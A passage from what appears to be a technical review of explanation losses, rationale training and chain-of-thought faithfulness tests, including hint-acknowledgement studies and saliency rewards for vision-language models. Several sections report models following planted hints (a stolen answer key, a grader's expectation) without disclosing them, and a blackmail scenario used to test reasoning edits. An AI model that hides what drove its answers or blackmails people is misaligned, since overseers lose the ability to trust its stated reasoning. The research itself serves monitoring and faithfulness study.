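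Single estimates can be far from this average, especially when rationales are long. A rationale's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, and each token adds its own random variation to the gradient. If every token adds about the same amount, the gradient estimate for a 1,000-token rationale has 100 times the variance of the estimate for a ten-token one. The 2022 survey gives an example from an earlier field, where researchers used the method to train a network to infer the grammatical structure of sentences. The structures from separate training runs agreed with each other about as little as random structures would.

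A common remedy is to subtract a constant *b*, called a baseline, from *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) in the second term. This leaves the average unchanged because ∇ₓ log *p*(*r* | *x*) averages to zero over rationales. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses the average reward of several rationales for the same prompt as its baseline when training the model that writes them. A baseline often helps, but in the example, a baseline of 0.86 changes the two estimates to 0.02 and 1.60, which increases their variance about 26-fold. A baseline of 0.14 would make both estimates exactly right, but finding it requires knowing the probabilities in advance.

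### Squaring a noisy estimate

An explanation loss squares the gradient, and this creates a further problem. For any random estimate,

E[*ĝ*²] = (E[*ĝ*])² + Var(*ĝ*)

so the square of a single estimate is too large on average by the estimate's variance. Compare the model above with a second one that writes its rationales in the same way but gives answer 1 with probability 0.86 after either of them. The hint affects the second model's rationale but never its answer.

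| Quantity, with the full hint | Hint changes the answer | Hint changes only the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.178 | 0 |
| Estimate after *R*₁ (probability 0.9) | 0.209 | 0.189 |
| Estimate after *R*₀ (probability 0.1) | −0.099 | −1.701 |
| Square of the true gradient | 0.032 | 0 |
| Average square of one estimate | 0.040 | 0.321 |
| Average product of two independent estimates | 0.032 | 0 |

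The penalty should be zero for the second model, but squaring a single estimate makes it eight times the penalty for the model that follows the hint, so training would favour the wrong model. Averaging over ten rationales before squaring divides the excess by ten, but the second model's penalty would still be 0.032, about the same as the first model's true penalty.

Multiplying two independent estimates solves the problem, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages:

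E[*ĝ*(*r*) *ĝ*(*r*′)] = (E[*ĝ*])²

The program generates two rationales *r* and *r*′ for the same prompt, computes an estimate from each, and multiplies the two entry by entry on the masked words. The result is correct on average but still noisy. It can even be negative, as when the first model writes *R*₁ once and *R*₀ once. Changing the parameters also changes which rationales the model tends to write, so the gradient of the penalty needs another score-function term:

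∇_θ E[*ĝ*(*r*) *ĝ*(*r*′)] = E[ ∇_θ(*ĝ*(*r*) *ĝ*(*r*′)) + *ĝ*(*r*) *ĝ*(*r*′) ∇_θ(log *p*(*r* | *x*) + log *p*(*r*′ | *x*)) ]

A simpler alternative is to penalise the prompt-to-answer and prompt-to-rationale gradients separately. If both are zero on the hint for every rationale, the total gradient is zero too. Each penalty is an average of squares rather than the square of an average, so a single rationale gives an unbiased estimate. However, the prompt-to-rationale penalty is the same for the two models in the table, because they write in the same way. It would also discourage a model from mentioning a hint in order to reject it.

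### Logarithms of the total probability

Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in their loss. For a model that writes a rationale first, the corresponding gradient is

∇ₓ log *P*(*a* | *x*) = ∇ₓ*P*(*a* | *x*) / *P*(*a* | *x*)

Both parts of the fraction are averages over rationales, and dividing one estimate by another gives a biased result. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that samples give no unbiased estimate of the corresponding gradient in training, and uses a lower bound instead:

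log *P*(*a* | *x*) ≥ Eᵣ[log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*)]

The lower bound equals the true log probability when every rationale leads to the same answer probability. Raising the bound is a reasonable way to train a model to answer correctly, but the bound's gradient can be misleading as an attribution. In the hint example, the true log probability is −0.15 and the bound is −0.35. The gradient on the hint is 0.21 for the log probability and 0.58 for the bound, so using the bound makes the hint look almost three times as influential as it is.

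An earlier method avoids the bound. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) shows that rationales sampled from *p*(*r* | *x*, *a*), the distribution given both the question and the correct answer, would give an unbiased gradient of the log probability. A model cannot sample from this distribution directly, so the method stores one rationale per training question and repeatedly replaces it at random, following rules that preserve the distribution. Every parameter update changes the distribution, so the stored rationales lag behind it and the method has to keep updating them.

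### Answers with many tokens

Applied to a language model's next token, the sum of log probabilities in the original explanation loss would have about 50,000 terms, and the correct token would count no more than any nonsensical one. It is more sensible to use only the log probability of the answer, which is the sum over its tokens:

log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *r*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

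Longer answers then tend to have larger gradients, so Wei and colleagues divide by the number of tokens. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) considers several ways to combine the token probabilities into one score for a rationale, including the arithmetic and geometric means. The choice affects which tokens dominate the attribution. If three answer tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is equally sensitive to a small change in each. The geometric mean is nine times as sensitive to the third as to either of the other two, so an attribution based on it would mostly reflect the model's uncertainty about that token.

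A mask may apply to only part of an answer. In a medical summary, a patient's age may be irrelevant to the diagnosis but necessary for the dose. Using a different mask for each token requires a separate input gradient for each token, which multiplies the computation by the length of the answer. The same answer can also be worded in different ways, such as "yes" and "that is correct", so the probability of one wording is not the probability of the answer.

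### Several valid rationales for one answer

One person may calculate 17 × 6 as 60 + 42, and another as 120 − 18. Both methods are valid, but they use different intermediate numbers, so marks on the steps of one cannot be applied to the other. Wang and colleagues also point out that an answer can have more than one valid rationale. They warn that requiring the rationale alone to determine the answer can produce poor rationales that simply reveal the answer.

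Incomplete highlights on the prompt cause a similar problem. If a film review praises both the acting and the script but the annotator marked only the acting, a loss that treats all other words as irrelevant penalises a rationale about the script.

Free-text rationales, such as the earlier remark about race tracks and yards, often do not correspond to any part of the prompt, so there is nothing for an explanation loss to apply to. A model can instead learn to write the human explanation, but the loss used for this compares the model's text with the human's and does not measure what influenced the model's answer.

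### Training on human text and running on the model's own

A human rationale in the right form may still be the wrong text on which to measure a gradient. If the training program places a person's explanation *r*ₕ before the answer, it can penalise ∇ₓ log *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*ₕ). After training, however, the model's answers depend on rationales it has generated, and a small gradient after *r*ₕ does not guarantee a small one after those. Human explanations also cannot replace the sampled rationales in the formula for the total gradient, because the average is over rationales the model would generate. Correcting for the difference would require weighting each human text by the probability that the model writes it divided by the probability that a person does, and nobody knows the second probability.

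Macar and colleagues tested how models respond to text from different sources, using scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the fourth source, they repeatedly let the model continue from the insertion point and kept continuations with the intended meaning.

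Sentences from the first three sources had effects close to zero on the final decision. Sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% of the model's own. Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign sentences fit the context poorly, so the model ignores them or corrects itself.

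*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* found that inserted hints had large effects, so models do not always ignore text they did not write. The task probably matters, since leaving an item off a list is a smaller change than abandoning a plan. Either way, how much a human rationale influences a model does not reliably indicate how much the model's own rationale would.

### The cost of second derivatives

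All these penalties require second derivatives, which were easy to compute for the small classifiers of 2017 but use a lot of memory in a language model because of its attention layers. For *N* tokens, each attention head computes an *N* × *N* table of weights. With four texts of 8,192 tokens each and 12 heads per layer, the tables in one layer have about 3.2 billion entries, or 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Differentiating twice in the ordinary way requires several sets of tables this size.

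*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fast method that avoids storing the tables by working through them in small blocks and recomputing the blocks during the backward pass. This provides the first derivative, but an explanation loss also needs the derivative of that backward pass. The models in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) update some of their weights as they process text, so training them also involves gradients of gradients, and it could not use one of the standard fast implementations. At 8,000 tokens, training took 3.4 times as long as for an ordinary model with full attention.

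*FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, PyTorch, the most widely used software for this research, still had no fast version of its standard attention function that supported second derivatives. Programs that need second derivatives have to use a slower version that stores the tables. With that version, a single attention layer of the size described above ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

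Specialised programs have reduced the memory and time required. *GradMem* (2026), which stores text in a model's memory by gradient descent, cut peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes at only 1,024 tokens, and backward-pass time from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds. Givans and colleagues go further with an exact method that never stores a full table. It makes one pass along the table's rows and another along its columns, and carries only two numbers per token from the first to the second. An earlier program, FlashBack, also avoided storing the tables, but took 1.6 to 9.4 times as long in their tests.

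The table compares PyTorch's slow version with the new method for one complete training step that uses second derivatives and processes a single text.

| Model | Tokens | Time, PyTorch (ms) | Time, new method (ms) | Memory, PyTorch (GiB) | Memory, new method (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 8,192 | 1,208 | 319 | 249.2 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,096 | 653 | 247 | 152.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4,096 | 569 | 365 | 128.6 | 59.9 |

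An explanation loss requires the same operation that Givans and colleagues use, although they did not test such a loss. If **g** is the input gradient on the masked words, the derivative of ½‖**g**‖² with respect to the parameters equals the derivative of **g** · **v**, where **v** is a copy of **g** that training treats as constant. Their method computes derivatives of this form through the attention layers.

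The models in these tests are small by the standards of 2026, and rationales can be much longer than 8,192 tokens. The new method handled 262,144 tokens in a single attention layer, but the rest of a network needs memory too. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, a full step on four texts of 32,768 tokens took 125 GiB of memory. The method also cannot yet restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens in models whose attention heads share some of their calculations, as all three models above do.

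An unbiased penalty on the total gradient requires even more computation, because each prompt needs at least two generated rationales and second derivatives through the probability of every token in them. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) avoids second derivatives by using the rationale-to-answer gradient only as a fixed weight in reinforcement learning.

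## Training models to write human rationales

The usual substitute for an attribution penalty needs no second derivatives. Developers add a person's explanation to the training text and fine-tune the model to reproduce it along with the answer. For a prompt *x*, a human rationale *r* and an answer *a*, each a sequence of tokens, the loss is

*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁) − Σᵢ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *r*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

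Each term is the ordinary cross-entropy for one token, given the correct text before it. The first sum falls as the model assigns more probability to the human's words, and the second falls as it assigns more to the correct answer. Neither sum measures whether the model's answer would change if the rationale were different.

Suppose two models give the same probability to the annotator's explanation for the earlier swimming-dog pair, that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, and both give "contradiction" a probability of 0.9. Their losses are identical even if one derives the label from the explanation and the other derives it from "sleeping", one of the dataset's give-away words. A rationale that supported a different label would distinguish the two models, but annotators explain only the correct label, so the training data contain no such case.

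The loss may still lead a model to use the rationale. Hase and Bansal (2021) point out in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that free-text explanations for inference and question answering tend to reveal the label. A model can therefore easily lower the second sum by copying the label from the rationale. But the loss falls just as much if the model gets the label any other way.

Rationales are also much longer than most answers. Raising the probability of a one-token answer from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59. Raising the probability of each token in a 20-token rationale from 0.40 to 0.42 lowers it by 0.98, so imitating the annotator's wording slightly better can reduce the loss more than greatly improving the answer.

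### Rationale first or answer first

Developers can also put the answer before the rationale. By the rules of probability,

*p*(*r* | *x*) *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) *p*(*r* | *x*, *a*)

so both orders describe the probability of the same pair of texts. They differ when the model generates text, because each token can depend only on earlier ones. A rationale that follows the answer comes too late to affect it, and a program could stop the model after the label without changing the prediction. Training on such rationales can improve the answers only by changing the weights that produce both. When the rationale comes first, the answer can use its intermediate steps, but a mistake in those steps can also mislead it.

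In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Alexis Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested the answer-first order, which earlier work had found to perform better in fine-tuning. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who developed the gradient penalty.) They used six models from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were natural language inference, with explanations collected by Camburu and colleagues, and multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each training example appeared twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and rationale. In initial experiments this had worked better than using only the second version, possibly because the second version alone put too much emphasis on writing rationales.

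To measure reliance on spurious features, the researchers looked for words that correlated with a label in the training data. They then collected the test examples in which these words would predict the wrong label. This "hard" subset had 333 sentence pairs for the inference task.

Rationales helped mainly when there was little training data. With 1,000 training pairs, they raised the accuracy of the medium-sized GPT-2 on the hard subset by 3.6 points, from 47.6%. With 50,000 pairs, they lowered it by 1.4 points. The smaller BART model gained 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs and lost 4.5 with 10,000. The larger BART model gained with little data and showed no clear loss with more. Within each family, larger models generally benefited more. On the common-sense questions, most gains on the hard subset were no larger than the standard error.

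As a control, the researchers shuffled the rationales so that each example had an explanation written for a different one, to test whether their content mattered. The table shows results for the larger BART model with 1,000 training pairs, averaged over five runs. In the edited pairs, people had changed a sentence to change the label.

| Training | Ordinary test pairs | Edited pairs | Hard subset |
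|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, accuracy (%) | 84.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Change with matching rationales | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Change with shuffled rationales | −0.6 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

Random highlights often helped as much as human ones in the experiments of Herrewijnen and colleagues, but shuffled explanations did harm. Generic regularisation therefore does not explain the gain here, although the gain of 2.0 points on the hard subset is only about twice its standard error. The kind of explanation also mattered. On 1,000 common-sense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right raised the same model's test accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. The explanations of wrong options still did harm when they were cut to a similar length.

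### Accuracy and reliability with the rationale first

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the rationale before the answer and used a larger model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it separately on 18 datasets, with 20,000 examples each, and compared this format with training on answers alone. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer, so the experiment tests the training format rather than the value of human knowledge.

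Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. It rose on two sets of science questions and by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems. This pattern held for several other models and for rationales from stronger generators.

The researchers also measured reliability, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They sampled ten responses to each question and took the most common answer. If seven responses agreed on it, the confidence was 0.7. They then sorted the answers into bins *B*ₘ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

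ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ|/*N*) · |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 1 but only 45 of those are right, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15.

Training with rationales lowered calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets, compared with training on answers alone. On the five datasets with the largest improvements, the error averaged 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training with rationales. Across all datasets, changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this correlation to the difficulty of the tasks, but part of it may follow from how calibration error is defined. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, its confidence is 1, so its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers and falls whenever accuracy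 rises.

Difficulty does seem to predict where rationales help. The researchers fitted a line relating the gain to the accuracy of training on answers alone. The published formula has a plus sign that must be a misprint, since it would predict gains of at least 67 points on every task. With a minus sign, the line is

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × (accuracy with answers only)

so rationales would stop helping once training on answers reached about 84%.

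### When an explanation adds information

Both results fit Hase and Bansal's 2021 account, which distinguishes three uses of explanations in training. An explanation can be a target that the model learns to generate, an extra input, or a constraint that makes training favour some models over others. Explanation regularisation is the third use. According to Hase and Bansal, no study up to then had improved accuracy by using free-text explanations as targets. They suggest that large models may already contain the information in the explanations, or be able to learn it from the labelled examples.

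They tested this with an artificial task in which they controlled what the model could know. Each input is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one particular integer occurs more often than another. The first integer is an index that determines two candidate pairs, and the second selects which pair to compare. For example, index 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and a following 1 selects the first pair. The explanation lists the index and both pairs.

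With 500 indices and ten training examples for each, a model trained on labels alone scored below 65%. Training on 50,000 examples raised its accuracy only to 87%, while a model that could look up explanations from earlier training examples scored over 98% with 5,000. When there were few indices and many examples of each, the model inferred the rule from the labels, and explanations added almost nothing. Explanations also helped only if they were easy to match to new inputs, and accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7% when the input did not include the index. On three real datasets, including that of Camburu and colleagues, looking up explanations did not improve results.

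In an experiment on spurious features, they arranged the training data so that the irrelevant pair always gave the same answer as the relevant one, then gave the model the relevant pair as its explanation. Test accuracy was only about 75%, which is what a model would get by predicting 1 whenever either pair gave that answer. The same explanation still failed when the pairs were uncorrelated, but an explanation listing all four integers then gave over 99% accuracy.

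A person would read the two integers as an instruction to count them, but to the model they are just more integers. It has to learn from the labels how an explanation relates to the task, and it cannot learn to ignore one pair from labels that fit both. An annotation mask avoids this problem because the penalty defines in advance what a mark means.

### Testing whether answers follow the rationale

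Accuracy does not show whether a model relies on the rationale it has written. Two papers from 2023 introduced most of the tests now in use. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether models that followed the bias mentioned it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the rationale short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the answer changed. They found that dependence on the rationale varied considerably between tasks.

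*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the first kind of test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. All of them were trained with reinforcement learning, so their reasoning was not simply an imitation of human explanations. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. A case counted as influenced if the answer changed to that option. One type of hint, which moved the target to the first position, produced few such cases, and the analysis excludes it.

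That left 10,276 influenced cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint as something the answer depended on. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only 7% of the variation. Young ran each prompt only once, so the influenced cases probably include some answers that changed by chance. Those cases had no influence to acknowledge, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

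Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same cases by a different method. A program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", and three other language models voted on the cases where it found none. The table gives the percentage of influenced cases that each method counted as faithful.

| Content of the hint | Influenced cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and vote |
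|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Question metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key lists it | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods disagreed on 885 cases, and in 883 of them only the phrase search and vote counted the reasoning as faithful. Most of these rationales presumably mention the professor without treating the opinion as a reason. The choice of method also changes the model rankings, although *Lie to Me* describes them as stable. Qwen3.5-27B came first by phrase search and vote but seventh according to Claude.

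Comparisons between studies are even less certain. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young found 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the judge's criteria may also have differed.

Which text the researchers examine also matters. In a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

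### Removing and corrupting steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used the second kind of test on 16 models. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached its answer, which they call sufficiency. The table shows both as percentages.

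| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, mathematics | Sufficiency, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |

Reasoning with low necessity can still be useful. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems when it reasoned first and 2% when it answered directly. Yet removing a single sentence from its reasoning almost never changed its answer, apparently because the remaining sentences were enough.

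Basu and Chakraborty conclude that steps matter because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This conclusion is less well supported than their measurements. They count Grok-4's reasoning mode, which had low necessity, among the models without such training. However, they based that classification on its behaviour, and its developer has not disclosed how it was trained.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead of counting changed answers. They corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it, and compared the margin *D* by which the correct answer's logit exceeded its strongest rival:

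score = 100 × (*D*_clean − *D*_corrupt) / |*D*_clean|

A score of 100 means the corruption removed the whole margin, and a negative score means it made the model more confident in the correct answer. On logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.3, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored 20.6, and Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 despite answering 99% of the puzzles correctly. A rise in the margin from 4 to 6.1, for example, would give a score of −52.5. Gemma evidently did not need the written steps to solve these puzzles. On arithmetic problems, the Llama and DeepSeek models both scored over 96. All three are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the study examined only questions they had answered correctly.

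### Why the tests disagree

Different tests can give opposite results for the same rationale. Zaman and Srivastava collected cases in which three small models followed a hint, and found that at least 80% of the rationales did not mention it. When they replaced each of these rationales with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so some of the rationales counted as unfaithful under the first test had influenced the answer. Their judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall, but the conclusion held when they used only rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

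The table shows how three simple models would do on a question with a hint. "Pass" means the test counts the rationale as faithful.

| How the model reaches its answer | Mentions the hint | Answer changes without the rationale | Answer changes without one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a rationale that the hint influenced but that does not mention it | Pass only if mentioned: fail | Pass | Pass |
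| Directly from the hint, which the rationale mentions | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| From a rationale that mentions the hint and repeats the conclusion in every step | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first test concerns what the rationale discloses, and the other two concern what the answer depends on. A monitor looking for improper influences needs the rationale to disclose them, while a user checking a calculation needs to know that the answer came from the steps shown.

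Zaman and Srivastava also ran a test that trains the model to forget the content of one step of the rationale, then checks whether its answer changes when it answers without writing a rationale. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the rationales that omitted the hint passed. Passing shows that the model's stored knowledge matches the rationale, but a rationale could pass even if the model produced its answer without using the written text.

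Zaman and Srivastava argue that many rationales are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 rationales per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's opinion was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. However, repeated sampling makes even an occasional mention likely to appear. If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the opinion, 16 samples give an 89% chance of at least one mention, yet someone who reads a single rationale usually won't see it mentioned.

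Scoring rules add to the disagreement. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a common score that counts a failure only when a change to the input alters the answer and the explanation does not mention that change. If 5 of 100 answers change and none of their explanations mentions the change to the input, the score is 95%. Scoring only those 5 answers would give 0%.

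A model's rationale can agree with its answer even when the model reached that answer by a shortcut, so agreement is limited evidence that the model used the rationale. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore requires the answer to match the intermediate reasoning both before and after the researchers edit that reasoning. Damaging a rationale can also lower accuracy just by confusing the model. To account for this, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes changes that imply a particular new answer and counts how often the model gives that answer.

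These distinctions also matter for training, because pressure on the text of a rationale can change the text without changing the model's behaviour. Basu and Chakraborty saw this on a small scale when they prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Compared with the standard prompt, the average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer went from 14.1% to 15.4%.

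## Using gradient attributions to train reasoning models

Explanation losses need second derivatives because the attribution is already a gradient and training differentiates it again. Reinforcement learning avoids this by treating the attribution score as a fixed number, which a program computes after the model writes a response. The score can serve as a reward, which makes the whole response more or less likely, or as a weight, which sets how strongly training adjusts each token.

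This also reduces the pressure on the model to manipulate its activations, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that standard policy-gradient methods do not directly push a model to do so. But a text can still score well for the wrong reason.

### From the answer back to the image

*Saliency-R1*, by Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses an attribution as a reward. It trains vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to write out their reasoning before answering. The human rationale is a box around the part of the image that matters for the question.

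The method starts by estimating how much each image patch contributes to a generated token. In every layer, each attention head adds information from earlier positions to the current one. The direct contribution of patch *p* to the token's logit is

*c*ₚ = Σₗ Σⱼ *α*ₗⱼₚ (**u** · **W**ₗⱼ**h**ₗ₋₁,ₚ)

where *α*ₗⱼₚ is the attention that head *j* in layer *l* gives to the patch, **h**ₗ₋₁,ₚ is the patch's vector in the layer below, **W**ₗⱼ converts it into what the head passes on, and **u** converts that into a logit. This splits up the forward pass and contains no gradient. It leaves out information that reaches the token through other positions. Gong and colleagues accept that loss because generation already computes most of the quantities in the formula.

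The second step traces the image's influence through the reasoning. In each head, the program multiplies the answer token's attention to each reasoning token by that reasoning token's attention to the patch, then adds the products. If an answer token gives 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention to two reasoning tokens, and those tokens give 0.2 and 0.4 of theirs to a patch, the combined weight is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.10. This combined weight replaces *α* in the formula. The program then sets negative contributions to zero and adds the maps of all the answer tokens to produce the final saliency map.

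The product of the two attention weights only roughly tracks the flow of information. Both weights come from the same layer, but an answer token attends to the reasoning tokens' vectors from before that layer, so it cannot yet receive what the reasoning tokens took from the image in that layer.

The score is the share of the map that falls inside the box:

share = (saliency inside the box) / (saliency in the whole image)

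Gong and colleagues expect a low share when a model bypasses its reasoning and takes its answer straight from the image. The formula does not ensure this, because the share does not depend on the total amount that flows through the reasoning. For example, the share is 40% if 10 units flow through the reasoning and 4 of them come from the box, and it is still 40% if the flow shrinks to 0.1 units and 0.04 come from the box.

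### One group of four responses

The total reward is the sum of three parts. Accuracy adds 1 if another language model judges the answer correct, format adds 1 if the reasoning and answer are in the right places, and saliency adds between 0 and 1. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), which retrains a model with this reward for comparison, notes that the released code also sets the saliency reward to zero when the format is wrong.

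The model then learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Gong and colleagues use groups of eight. The table works through an invented group of four, all in the right format.

| Response | Answer | Share in box | Total reward | Advantage | Advantage without saliency reward |
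|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 1 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.63 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.20 | 1.20 | −1.26 | −1 |

The update maximises the average over the group of

min(*ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*ᵢ) − *β* KL

where *ρ*ᵢ is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training raises the probability of responses 1 and 2 and lowers that of 3 and 4. The clipping removes any benefit from moving too far at once. With *ε* = 0.2, raising the probability of response 1 by more than 20% gains nothing further. The KL term penalises drift from a reference model.

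When every answer is correct, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in the saliency reward. If responses 3 and 4 had been correct too, the rewards would be 2.40, 2.10, 2.50 and 2.20, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Response 2 would then have an advantage of −1.26, as low as that of the worst wrong answer in the original group. Without the saliency reward, all four advantages would be zero. On easy questions, training can therefore make a correct response less likely solely because of its saliency map.

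### Did the boxes help?

Gong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on 272,881 examples of written reasoning, then trained them with GRPO on 8,080 questions with boxes. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average of the published scores on nine benchmarks.

| Training | Share of map in box (%) | Highest point in box (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
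| None (original model) | 19.3 | 24.5 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.7 | 29.0 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO without saliency reward | 25.3 | 32.6 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with saliency reward | 30.1 | 38.6 | 68.6 |

More than half of the rise in the share occurred without the saliency reward. Adding the reward raised the average score by 1.5 points, but over half of this gain came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can find the odd one out among similar objects. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a gain of that size could be due to chance.

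The ablations are harder to interpret. A model trained with only the saliency reward, which does not measure whether an answer is correct, averaged 68.0, more than the model trained on accuracy and format. Replacing the logit contributions with plain attention gave 67.8. Scoring the maps of the reasoning tokens or the answer tokens directly, without tracing one through the other, gave 66.6 in both cases, below GRPO with no saliency reward. Skipping the initial fine-tuning gave 64.3, below the original model.

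None of these variants used randomly placed boxes, a control that matters because Shrestha and colleagues found that meaningless image regions improved an earlier generation of models as much as regions marked by people. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also rewards attention to marked regions, describes a related control that adds random noise to the attention map before scoring it. This tests whether the reward depends on the model's real attention, but random boxes would be the test of whether human judgement matters. The paper also warns that improving perception may weaken symbolic reasoning.

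Gong and colleagues checked their maps by deletion. They removed the most salient 5% of pixels and measured the log-likelihood of the model's own output, on a scale where the original image scores 100 and a blank one 0. On an image captioning dataset, the score fell to 71.0 with their maps and to 76.4 with the next best method. But they ran this test on a 3-billion-parameter model without the saliency training, so it gives little evidence of whether the maps stayed faithful after that training.

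A test of the trained 7-billion-parameter model measured its accuracy after noise was added to the foreground or background of each image. The test does not use the saliency map, so it is an independent check. The columns of the published table appear to be out of order, because as printed they show accuracy rising with more noise. With the columns reordered to fit the paper's description, mild foreground noise lowered the trained model's accuracy by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0, while mild background noise lowered them by 8.0 and 6.9. The trained model therefore seems to depend more on the foreground than the original does but, contrary to the paper's claim, no less on the background. The test also compares the trained model with the original, not with a model trained using GRPO without the saliency reward, so some of the change may come from other parts of the training.

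The method avoids two of the difficulties with generated rationales. The box marks a region of the image, so it applies to any rationale the model writes, and training scores the model's own text instead of a person's. The saliency reward does not test whether the reasoning follows from what is in the box. A model's attributions could fall on the right object and earn the full reward even if its rationale describes that object wrongly.

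### Weighting each token's credit

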